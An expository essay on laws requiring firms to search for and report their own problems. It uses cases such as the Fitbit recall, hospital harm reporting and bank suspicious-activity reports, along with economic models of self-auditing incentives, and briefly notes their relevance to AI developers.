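# Requiring firms to examine themselves and report what they find: effort, incentives and audit quality, with application to AI developers

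## What a duty to self-examine and report consists of

Many laws require or encourage companies to look for problems in their own activity and report what they find to an authority. Banks check payments for signs of money laundering, meat processors look for points where food could become contaminated, and makers of household goods read complaints for signs of a dangerous defect. Some recent laws put similar duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

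Self-examination is a firm's search of its own activity for violations, hazards or suspicious events. A self-report is the notice the firm sends to an authority about something that search found. The literature has no settled vocabulary for these practices. In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the economist Stafford (2005) uses "self-policing" for a firm turning itself in and "self-reporting" for the information on its conduct that a firm must supply whether or not it broke a rule. She notes that other writers often use "self-reporting" for both.

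### One smartwatch through five steps

A regime of this kind has five steps. The firm looks for problems, records what it finds, judges whether the finding is reportable, and reports it, and the authority then acts. The case of the Fitbit Ionic, a smartwatch, involved all five. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set out its staff's allegations in *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; Fitbit, LLC* (2025). Fitbit settled without admitting any of them.

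Fitbit distributed about 1.02 million of these watches in the United States between 2017 and 2021. From 2018 into 2020, customers told the company that the watch had overheated on their wrists, and some had burns. Gathering this information took little effort at first, because customers volunteered it. Somebody still had to record the complaints in a way that would reveal a pattern, since it takes many reports to distinguish a probable defect from a fluke. By the time of the recall, Fitbit had received at least 115 reports of overheating in the United States, 78 of them with burn injuries.

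Fitbit then had to judge whether the fault was reportable. A fault like this is reportable if it could create a substantial risk of injury, and CPSC tells firms that this applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. A firm has 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. If it is truly unsure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. In early 2020 Fitbit began a firmware update meant to reduce overheating, so people in the company had evidently connected the complaints with the battery by then. Reports of burns continued after the update began. CPSC staff charged that Fitbit had enough information to require a report and did not report immediately. The Commission and Fitbit announced a recall in March 2022, and in January 2025 the Commission provisionally accepted a settlement with a civil penalty of $12.25 million.

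A problem can be missed at any of these steps, and hospitals miss many before anyone drafts a report. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems contained cases it had already identified in which care had harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, half were absent, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly and staff did not think the event counted. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined whether 94 captured events were reported to an outside body. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. Fifteen is a small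 sample, but the pattern of underreporting is fairly clear. A tougher penalty for late reports would do little about the events that hospitals never recorded.

An audit can examine the process at each of these points, as the Fitbit settlement illustrates. The company had to set up systems for tracking and reviewing claims, including warranty claims, which bears on looking and recording. It had to make sure that safety information reached the staff responsible for compliance "whether or not an injury has been reported", and to give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, both of which bear on judgment. It had to keep compliance records for at least five years and show them to CPSC staff on request. For one year it also had to audit the whole programme internally and give the results in a report sworn under penalty of perjury.

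It matters a good deal who does the auditing. An internal audit function is a unit inside the firm, independent of the managers it checks, that reports to the board on whether controls work. Attestation is an outside auditor's signed opinion on a firm's own assessment, or on the controls the firm describes. A back-check is a repeat of part of an audit by someone else, to test whether the first result was true. Suppose a watchmaker's internal auditors pull fifty warranty claims and find that all of them reached the safety team. An attesting firm might sign an opinion that the tracking system works as management describes it. A back-checker would trace some of the same claims again to see whether the auditors were right. The inspector general's hospital study resembles a back-check, because the investigators knew from another source what the hospitals should have found.

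### A duty to look, a duty to report, a reward for volunteering

Food safety regulation offers a clear example of a duty to self-examine. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points, a system that the US Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry processors in 1996. A plant must examine each stage of production, list what could go wrong, and find the points at which it can control each hazard. For each point, it must set a limit, decide how often to check it, and plan what to do when a reading falls outside it. The plant must also keep extensive records, and government inspectors may read the plan and all the records and take their own samples. The plan does not need approval beforehand, but a plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or it never did the analysis, even if all its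 meat is clean.

The rule behind the Fitbit case requires a firm to report information it has obtained. On its own, this would favour manufacturers that keep their complaints departments small, because they would learn less and have less to report. CPSC partly corrects for this by presuming, after the 10 working days, that the firm knows whatever a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found. The duty to report therefore becomes partly a duty to investigate, but only for a firm that already has a first hint of trouble.

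Some regimes reward firms that audit themselves and report violations, but do not require the audit. Under the 1995 Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a factory that finds a violation through a documented self-audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days pays a reduced civil penalty or none, as Stafford explains. Reducing or waiving a fine because the firm found, disclosed and corrected the violation itself is called penalty relief. The policy gives more relief for violations found through systematic audits. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) note in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that a firm that finds a violation some other way, but meets the other conditions, gets only 75 percent off the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence.

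### Why regulators rely on firms, and the conflict this creates

The usual justification for leaving the search to the firm, which has the most to lose from it, starts with the firm's knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the people with the most information about risks and how to control them work inside the firms, and that this matters most where firms differ from one another and the harm is hard to measure from outside. Bamberger (2006) makes a similar point about complex risk, which takes a different form in each firm and so fits poorly into a uniform rule. Firms also have ready access to their own operations. The old method of meat inspection, known as "poke and sniff", relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, and microbes are hard to detect that way. Somebody has to monitor the production line while it runs, and the plant's own staff are already there.

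Cost is another reason to have firms examine themselves. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 1999 EPA finding that about half of the American states lacked the resources to carry out the inspections they had committed to. It also cites a study of the Los Angeles garment trade, where the US Department of Labor encouraged clothing brands to monitor their own suppliers. The brands and the monitors they hired carried out more than 10,000 audits in 1998, ten times the number of state and federal inspections. The same study found that this monitoring was erratic and often departed from the government's guidelines, so poor quality may have offset much of the gain in volume.

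A firm that examines itself bears the expense of the search and of dealing with whatever it finds. A watchmaker that reads every complaint carefully has to pay the readers, and if they find a defect, it faces a recall and perhaps a lawsuit. Most of the benefit goes to customers it will never hear from. Companies do have their own reasons to look, since a defect usually costs less if caught early, but they may still search less than the public would want. Toffel and Short call self-disclosure a behavioural paradox for this reason, and the studies they review suggest that companies come forward mostly when they fear that the authority will catch them anyway. Economists have built formal models of when a firm does better not to look at all.

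A firm's search effort is the money, staff, access and skill it devotes to self-examination. A regulator usually cannot see this effort. It can check that a compliance department exists, but it can hardly tell whether the staff have the standing to demand an awkward file from the engineers. The firms that most need watching may also be the weakest at examining themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by deterrence.

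### What a count of reports can and cannot measure

The number of reports a firm files is an unreliable guide to its hidden effort, because two kinds of error affect it. The firm may fail to report a real problem (a missed report, or false negative), or it may report something that was not a problem (a needless report, or false positive). Regulators often tolerate needless reports to avoid missed ones. CPSC staff advise firms "when in doubt, report", and the agency acknowledges that many of the reports it receives require no corrective action.

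A little algebra shows why the count misleads. Let N be the number of real problems in a firm, d the share of them that its search finds, r the share of those findings that it reports, and F the number of needless reports. The number of reports is then

R = N × d × r + F

and the authority sees only R. Take a firm with 10 real problems that finds nine and reports all nine. Another firm has 90 real problems, searches badly, finds nine and reports all nine. A third has no problems whatever and sends in nine doubtful cases to be safe. Each files nine reports. By the same arithmetic an empty file can mean a clean firm (N is zero), a careless search (d is zero) or a firm that keeps its findings to itself (r is zero).

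The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for example, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. The agency cautions readers about the figures on its page for the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost at once. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was switched on. A manufacturer with good data can therefore report more crashes than one with poor data merely because it knows of more. Companies also do not have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. A company that learns something new must update its report, but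 it has no duty to gather further details.

Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver has to keep watching the road, show that a manufacturer can go weeks without knowing about even a fatal crash. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), listed inadequate manufacturer awareness of crashes among the safety issues in its report. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* draws the details from that investigation. Ford had data links to its cars for evaluating the system, but had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of the crash in Philadelphia when investigators contacted it a month afterward. Without the post and the contact from investigators, Ford's record might have omitted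 both crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make clear that a manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its vehicles has a duty to identify crashes as well as report them.

A count can rise because recording has improved. HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals' systems captured only 14 percent of harm events, compared with about half in the later study. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, the number of logged events would have more than tripled, and a reader who saw only the logs would have concluded that hospitals had become far more dangerous. The inspector general could tell better recording from worse care because it had a separate estimate of N, which few regulators have.

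### Effort, value and quality

Any regime that relies on self-examination therefore has to answer three questions. Do its penalties and rewards make firms search harder, or do they mainly change what firms write down? Do the reports tell the authority about serious problems it did not know about, without burying them among needless reports? Who checks the quality of the search, what access do they have, and who pays them?

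Evidence on effort, incentives and audit quality exists for banks, polluters, listed companies, factories in Gujarat, India, and the aircraft maker Boeing, but the rules in these fields differ in whether a firm must examine itself at all. Penalty relief may lead a factory to audit itself when it doesn't have to, but that is little evidence of how hard a firm will search when searching is compulsory. A fine for failing to report also affects a company that must search differently from one that can escape the fine by staying ignorant. A finding from one field can suggest what to expect of AI developers, but it applies only to the extent that their duties are similar.

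## Why a firm may prefer not to look

### When the offender already knows

A firm's choice not to look is easier to understand after considering the simpler choice of whether to admit something it already knows. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who know they have done something harmful and must decide whether to admit it. An authority examines a random share of the population and fines anyone it catches. A person deciding whether to stay silent considers the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the fine is $1,000 and the authority examines one person in ten, the expected fine is $100.

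Kaplow and Shavell would let anyone who confesses pay that $100 for certain. Staying silent also costs $100 on average, so a guilty person gains nothing by hiding, and a discount of one dollar would make confessing cheaper. Offending is no more attractive than before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. If 200 people in a population of 1,000 have offended and all of them confess, examining one in ten of the rest takes 80 examinations instead of 100. Confessing also replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

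Handling the reports also costs money, because the authority now collects fines from every offender, where it used to collect from one in ten. By the paper's formula, an authority that examines one person in ten saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. Kaplow and Shavell still thought governments used self-reporting too little, because the discount for admitting an offence was often modest even where punishment was far from certain.

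All of this assumes that offenders know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell concede that some may not, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Such ignorance is common in environmental law. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) cite an estimate that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four facilities in Texas. A company in that position cannot report violations until it has paid to search for them, so a reduced penalty for reporting helps only if it also makes the search worth the cost.

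### How a search can count against the firm

The Coors Brewing Company conducted a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known about the violations without the review.

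Their model of the problem needs five quantities:

- i, the cost of searching
- c, the cost of repairing what the search finds
- h, the harm if nobody repairs it
- p₁, the detection probability (the chance that the authority learns of the problem) if the firm has searched
- p₀, the detection probability if it has not

The crucial assumption is that p₁ is larger than p₀. A search creates records that an inspector may find, and employees learn about problems that one of them may later reveal. A firm that has not searched cannot repair anything, because it doesn't know what is wrong.

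Suppose a factory has a leak that will do harm of 100 unless it is repaired. Searching for the leak costs 20 and repairing it costs 40, so society gains 40 if the factory does both. The agency catches 30 percent of leaks at factories that have searched and 15 percent at those that have not.

The agency sets the fine to guide the factory's decision about repair. Once the factory has found the leak, it will compare the cost of repair with the expected fine for leaving it. The agency wants the factory to weigh the full harm of 100, so the expected fine, 0.30 × F, must equal 100, which makes F about 333. A factory that has searched and found the leak will then repair it if the repair costs less than the harm.

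But the same fine gives the wrong answer one step earlier. Looking and repairing costs the factory 20 + 40 = 60. Not looking costs it 0.15 × 333 = 50. The factory does not look, and society loses the 40 it would have gained. In symbols, a firm facing one fine for everybody searches only if

i + c < (p₀ / p₁) × h

when it should search whenever i + c < h. Here p₀ / p₁ is one half, so the factory gives the harm only half its true weight.

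Raising the fine above 400 would get this factory to search, since 15 percent of 400 is 60. But the expected fine after a search would then be at least 120, so firms would spend up to 120 on repairs that prevent harm of only 100.

So far we have assumed that the search finds a leak worth repairing. Suppose instead that the factory doesn't know what kind of leak it has, and that repair is equally likely to cost 40 or 150. If it costs 150, society is better off living with the harm. The search is still worthwhile for society, because it costs 20 and has a one in two chance of saving 60, for an average gain of 10. But the factory has a reason not to search, because if the repair turns out to be too expensive, it will have paid 20 to double its own chance of a fine.

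The discussion so far has assumed strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Lawyers might suggest a negligence rule instead, under which a firm pays only if it failed to make a repair that was worth making. This would remove the penalty for finding a leak that nobody should repair. It would leave the other distortion in place, because a factory that has not looked would still be less likely to pay for the leaks it ought to have repaired. Pfaff and Sanchirico observe that public debate had focused entirely on the extra risk that a search brings, and they show algebraically that firms also undervalue the benefits of searching.

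The remedy is to make the expected fine 100 whether or not the factory has searched. When the agency catches a factory, it then pays 333 if it has searched and 667 if it has not. In the original example, not looking now costs 100 and looking costs 60, so the factory saves 40 by searching, the same amount that society saves. The table shows the expected costs for the factory that does not know which leak it has.

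| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Does the firm look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine of 333 for any leak | 90 | 50 | No |
| A fine of 333, only for leaks worth repairing | 40 | 25 | No |
| A fine of 333 after a search, 667 without one | 90 | 100 | Yes |

Under the last rule, the lower fine depends only on whether the firm searched, so it applies even if the firm neither repaired the leak nor told anyone about it. The EPA's Audit Policy requires both repair and disclosure.

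### Three signs that a firm has searched

The agency can charge two different fines only if it can tell which firms have searched, which it usually cannot. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three things the agency could observe instead: how it found the violation, whether the firm disclosed the violation, and what the firm had left unrepaired.

How the agency found a violation is informative because a firm's audit leaves traces. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, an early draft of the same paper, Pfaff and Sanchirico (1997) argue this from firms' complaint that their audits help the agency catch them. If an audit helped the agency, the agency must have seen some part of it and can give the firm credit for that part.

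They work an example with the same detection rates, 30 percent after a search and 15 percent without. Among the firms that searched and that the agency caught, it found a revealing document in 70 percent of cases. Among those that had not searched, it found one in only 20 percent. A firm that searched therefore has a 21 percent chance of detection with a document and a 9 percent chance of detection without. For a firm that did not search, the chances are 3 percent and 12 percent. Let x be the fine when there is a document and y the fine when there is none, both as multiples of the harm. The expected fine has to equal the harm in either case:

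0.21x + 0.09y = 1

0.03x + 0.12y = 1

The solution is x = 4/3 and y = 8. If the harm is 100, a firm pays 133 when the inspector finds an audit report and 800 when the inspector finds none. The published article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but this must be a slip, because the expected fine would then be 79 for a firm that had searched and 97 for one that had not, and the example requires 100 for both.

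The method is practical only if inspectors find documents much more often at firms that searched than at firms that did not. Suppose the agency found documents in 50 percent of its cases against firms that had searched and 40 percent of the rest. The equations would still have a solution, but the agency would have to fine a firm with no documents 20 times the harm (y = 20) and pay a firm with documents 13.3 times the harm for having polluted (x = −13.3), which no legislature would approve. Firms might also keep audit reports that took little effort to produce. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider this a smaller danger than false disclosure, because faking the evidence of an audit at least costs something.

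In the model, disclosure can serve as a sign that a firm has searched, because only a firm that has searched has anything to disclose. Suppose the agency fines the factory 100 for a leak it discloses and 667 for a leak the agency finds itself. A factory that knows about its leak and keeps quiet faces an expected fine of 30 percent of 667, or 200, so if it doesn't repair the leak, it will disclose it and pay 100. A factory that has not looked faces an expected fine of 15 percent of 667, or 100. Looking and repairing still costs 60. The factory therefore looks, and repairs the leak if that is cheaper than paying 100.

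A factory whose repair would cost 150 discloses the leak, pays 100 and goes on leaking. This follows from counting harm and repair costs in the same units, and it accounts for much of the difference between the model and the EPA's policy. According to the early draft, the EPA may insist on correction because of a long-standing federal mandate to disregard the cost of correction.

The remaining sign is what the firm has failed to repair. Under a proposal that Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", the agency charges the ordinary fine for any harm it detects, and adds an extra fine if the firm would have repaired the problem had it known. For the factory with two possible leaks, the fine would be 333 for the leak that is expensive to repair and 1,000 for the cheap one. Not looking then costs the factory 100 on average and looking costs 90, so it looks. A firm that has searched never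 pays the extra fine, because it has already made the cheap repairs. The extra fine is in effect a fine for ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more severely if it knew about a problem and left it. To apply the extra fine, the agency needs at least a rough idea of what repairs cost across the industry.

### Firms that police their own employees

A firm has a reason to search for employee misconduct that it doesn't have for physical faults such as a leaking pipe, because some employees may refrain from wrongdoing if they expect the firm to catch them. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) asked whether this benefit is enough to make a firm monitor its staff when the law holds it liable for everything they do. Often it isn't, because monitoring reduces the firm's liability by preventing some offences but increases it by exposing more of those that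 still happen. Arlen had described these "perverse effects" and given the full proof in a 1994 article on corporate criminal liability.

Their example goes like this. Without monitoring, five employees commit an offence and the government detects one in five. With monitoring, only three do so, but the government detects half of these. If the fine for each detected offence is F and monitoring costs M, the firm's expected costs are

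without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

The firm is better off without monitoring however large the fine F is, and raising the fine increases that advantage. This problem is worse than the factory's, which a large enough fine could have solved.

The government can obtain a firm's findings fairly easily, because American companies cannot use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold their records. Arlen and Kraakman cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose own trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. Investigators later found evidence against the firm in its documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

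A duty to monitor avoids the problem. If a firm that monitors properly owes nothing for its employees' offences, what it finds cannot hurt it, and a fine for failing to monitor that is somewhat larger than the cost of monitoring is enough to make it monitor. But the firm then stops paying for harm that its business continues to cause, so its prices will be too low and it will produce too much. It will also have little reason to take precautions that no court would think to require, such as not tying bonuses to short-term profit.

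Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a combination, which they call a composite regime. Every firm pays a basic fine for each detected offence by its employees, even if it has done everything right, and the fine equals the harm divided by the detection probability. A firm that has failed to monitor, investigate or report pays considerably more. The arithmetic is the same as for the factory's two fines. Suppose each offence in their example does harm of 100. The detection probability is one half when a firm monitors, so the basic fine is 200, and the firm expects to pay 300, the harm from the three offences that remain. To make a firm that does not monitor expect to pay 500, the harm from its five offences, the law has to add a penalty of 300 to the basic fine for each detected offence. A firm will then monitor whenever it can do so for less than 200, the harm from the two offences that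 monitoring prevents.

The extra penalty also helps a firm convince its staff that it will look for offences and report them. A brokerage may announce that it records calls, but its brokers can't tell whether anyone listens to the recordings, or whether the brokerage would report an offence that would cost it money. They have more reason to believe the brokerage if the law punishes it for not listening. A firm can also try to persuade its staff by hiring outside monitors, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that it can withhold information from the monitors, or quietly agree with them that they won't look very hard.

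A duty to monitor is difficult to enforce because a court must decide how much monitoring was enough. It can establish fairly easily whether a firm installed cameras or tape recorders, but it is much harder to tell whether the people reviewing the tapes were paying attention, and a search for fraud consists mostly of human attention. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a badly specified duty to none, because it will produce some monitoring where strict liability may produce none. They judged that the US Sentencing Guidelines of 1991, which reduce penalties for companies with compliance programmes, did not give firms adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

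### How far the theory holds

These models simplify the search more than anything else. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's version, a firm either searches or does not, and a search reveals everything. Real searches vary in quality, and unless someone can tell a thorough search from a superficial one, a firm that sends a junior employee round with a checklist gets the same reduction in its fine as one that hires engineers for a month.

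The disclosure scheme also assumes that what firms disclose is true and complete. A factory with one serious leak and several trivial ones could disclose the trivial ones and hope that the agency then leaves it alone. A factory that has not looked at all might invent a moderate problem for the same purpose. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise both possibilities, and in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* they found that the typical violation disclosed to the EPA was relatively minor. Heavy penalties for failing to report can also produce too many reports, as economists have modelled for banks.

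The agency also needs to know the detection rates. Pfaff and Sanchirico are fairly confident that firms can supply them. A firm has every reason to lie about whether it has searched, they argue, but much less reason to lie in an industry-wide survey about how searching affects detection. Firms are also the ones complaining that audits get them caught, so the agency can ask them for statistics to prove it. Still, the policy could fail if the agency overestimates the rate. In the factory example, the agency charges 667 because it believes that it catches 15 percent of the leaks at factories that have not searched. If the true rate is below 9 percent, the expected fine drops below 60 and the factory goes back to not looking. This rate is hard to estimate because the agency would need to know how many violations neither it nor the firm has found.

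An agency still needs inspectors when firms audit themselves. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the inspectors to a peacetime army, which costs money even when it has nobody to fight. Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, worked out how much inspection is needed to make the threat of it credible. In her model, audits cost money but always detect violations, while inspections sometimes miss them. She found that self-auditing benefits society when audits and inspections are both cheap compared with the damage from violations. When inspections are expensive, keeping the threat credible costs more than the self-audits are worth.

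She also describes a model by Mishra, Newman and Stinson (1997) in which giving the regulator a right to see audit reports makes firms more inclined to audit, contrary to the firms' main complaint. Whether access discourages auditing therefore depends on the rest of the system, and theory alone cannot settle the question.

Penalty relief may affect a firm's conduct before the search begins. Stafford (2008) reviews the later models in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* and notes several in which a lower fine for firms that come forward reduces the care they take to avoid harm. Her own model separates accidental violations, such as a leaking tank, from deliberate ones, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill. Firms that disclose their accidental violations can earn gentler enforcement in future. She found that this may lead them to obey the law more carefully,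 but that under reasonable conditions disclosure may also replace deliberate compliance, so that a firm reports the leaking tank but keeps using the landfill.

The schemes also work only if firms can pay the fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that no upper limit constrains fines, while Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth. The cap hardly matters for an ordinary leak, but when the harm is very large it can make the schemes fail. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a process with a one in ten chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a search and repair costing $2 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the work is worth doing for society. The disaster would certainly be detected, but the firm cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, which is less than the cost of the work, so it does better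 not to look. A higher fine for firms that have not searched makes no difference, because either fine would take everything the firm owns.

Prison is one possible answer, and Kaplow and Shavell point out that threatening those who stay silent with it costs little if the threat persuades everyone to report. The threat is less effective against someone who has deliberately avoided finding out. Arlen and Kraakman note that a duty may work better than strict liability where a firm might be unable to pay. In the example, a regulator could check one such firm in four, before any disaster, and charge it $5 billion if it had not done the work. The firm could pay that amount, and the prospect of the charge would be enough to make it spend the $2 billion. But the regulator would have to distinguish a real search from a token one, and a firm that expected the check would have good reason to make a token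 search look real.

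## Banks: reporting suspicious transactions

American law requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid reporting by not looking, as a factory can when it never checks for leaks. Critics often complain that banks report too much.

### What a bank has to do

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains why American law requires two kinds of report from banks. A bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious. Launderers know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The definition of “suspicious” is deliberately vague so that launderers have no simple rule to work around. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a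 bureau of the US Treasury, which makes them available to investigators.

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash three times in one week. The bank's software may raise an alert, and an employee then checks whether the café's takings could explain the deposits. If the employee is still suspicious, the bank reports the deposits on a form, with a written description of what happened. FinCEN estimated that this took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, cites a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, in which banks reported only about 4 percent of the alerts their systems raised.

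Authorities can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transaction, but nobody fines it for reporting an innocent one, so a bank in doubt has a reason to report. Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, had an innocent transaction reported. Reporting doubtful cases mainly to avoid punishment for a missed report is called defensive filing. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks seemed increasingly convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

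Formally, a bank breaks the rules by having poor procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious activity. But Takáts argues that authorities judge those procedures by whether they caught the transactions that later looked suspicious, so in practice a bank is fined for failing to report a transaction.

The law also regulates how banks search for suspicious transactions. Every bank must have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and "an independent audit function to test programs". Apart from government examiners, the independent audit is the main check on how well a bank searches.

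### How many reports banks file, and how many anyone uses

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.193 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to FinCEN figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). All filers together, including casinos and money transmitters, filed more than 4.105 million, about 8 percent more than in 2024. FinCEN's annual report gives a higher total of 4.8 million for fiscal year 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*. The fiscal year begins three months before the calendar year, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap of 700,000. The higher series was already at 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 reports a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

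Figures on how often investigators use the reports come from the agencies that collect or use them. FinCEN found that about 15.4 percent of active FBI investigations in fiscal year 2023 had a direct link to suspicious activity reports or to the reports on large cash transactions (RegReport, *In 23 annual review FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to*, 2024). The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, said that 94 percent of their investigations in fiscal year 2025 used such reports (Bramwell, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, 2026). Tax investigators work mostly with financial records, so it is not surprising that their figure is higher than the FBI's.

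Both figures are shares of investigations. A bank or a regulator would also want to know the share of reports that anyone uses, but no such figure seems to be public. The two shares can be very different. Every investigation could involve a report even if investigators used only one report in a hundred.

### How a fine for missed reports can ruin the reports

Takáts (2011) built the first formal model of this system. The model follows a single transaction. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, and if it does, it receives a signal, sometimes wrong, that the transaction is suspicious or ordinary. The bank then decides whether to report. A report cannot convey how sure the bank is, so the government learns only that the bank reported. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether it has a report. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the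 bank.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. The signal marks 90 of the laundering transactions as suspicious, and also 90 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports only these 180 transactions, half of its reports are correct. Of the 820 unreported transactions, 10 are laundering, or about 1.2 percent.

The government chooses a probability I of discovering the truth about a transaction. Discovery costs it 60 × I², and each prosecution recovers harm worth 100. If q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, the government gains most by setting

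I = 100q / (2 × 60)

For reported transactions, q is 0.5, so the government discovers the truth in 42 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for unreported transactions. Altogether, it prosecutes about 38 of the 100 launderers.

Now suppose the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. A reported transaction then has only a 10 percent chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random. The government investigates each with a probability of about 8 percent and prosecutes about 8 launderers, as many as it would with no reports.

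Suppose the bank also spends 0.5 to monitor each transaction and 1 to file each report. After all costs to both sides, selective reporting produces a gain of about 1,200 on the 1,000 transactions. Leaving the bank out produces a gain of about 417. Reporting everything produces a loss of about 1,083, because the bank spends 1,500 on information that nobody can use.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. A bank that has seen an ordinary signal knows that the chance of laundering is 1.2 percent and the chance of discovery 1 percent, so it risks a fine about once in 8,000 such cases. Reporting the transaction to be safe costs 1. The bank will therefore report even ordinary transactions once the fine exceeds

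1 / (0.0122 × 0.01016) ≈ 8,069

The fine must also be large enough to make the bank look at all. Monitoring and selective reporting cost 0.5 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.68 per transaction, since 18 percent of transactions produce a suspicious signal. In return the bank avoids a fine on the 9 percent of transactions that are laundering and that it now reports, or rather on the 1 percent of these that the government would have discovered. The smallest fine that makes this worthwhile is

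0.68 / (0.09 × 0.01016) ≈ 744

Any fine between these limits sustains selective reporting. The table shows the bank's expected cost per transaction under four combinations, assuming the government discovers the truth about 1 percent of unreported transactions.

| Fine | Cost of a report | Bank does not look | Bank reports suspicious signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
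| 2,000 | 1 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10.16 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

At a fine of 500 the bank prefers not to look, but this would not last. If the government received no reports, it would investigate unreported transactions more often, and the bank would then want to look again. The model has no settled outcome for fines between about 91 and 744. The bank stops looking permanently only if the fine is below about 91.

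In the bottom row, a report costs only 0.05. The bank then needs a fine of at least 557 before it will monitor and report selectively, but any fine above 403 makes it report ordinary transactions as well, so no fine produces selective reporting. In general, with a signal of this accuracy, selective reporting is possible only if monitoring costs no more than 7.2 times as much as a report.

Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of about 0.02 is just enough to make selective reporting possible, and only for fines very close to 560. A fee of 0.95 brings the total cost of a report back to 1 and restores the original range of fines. The fee is meant only to make each bank consider how its reports dilute everyone else's, so the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Takáts also suggests exempting banks that report well from fines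 for a period. He expected technology to make reporting cheaper, which would make a fee more necessary. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose software drafts its reports.

Surprisingly, Takáts's model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm in the example doubles, the government investigates twice as hard, and a bank with an ordinary signal becomes twice as likely to be fined for not reporting. The highest fine at which banks still report selectively then drops from about 8,069 to about 4,034. A legislature that raised fines in response to a terrorist attack would be doing the opposite of what the model implies it should, and Takáts thinks the United States did this with the Patriot Act of 2001.

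### The evidence for crying wolf

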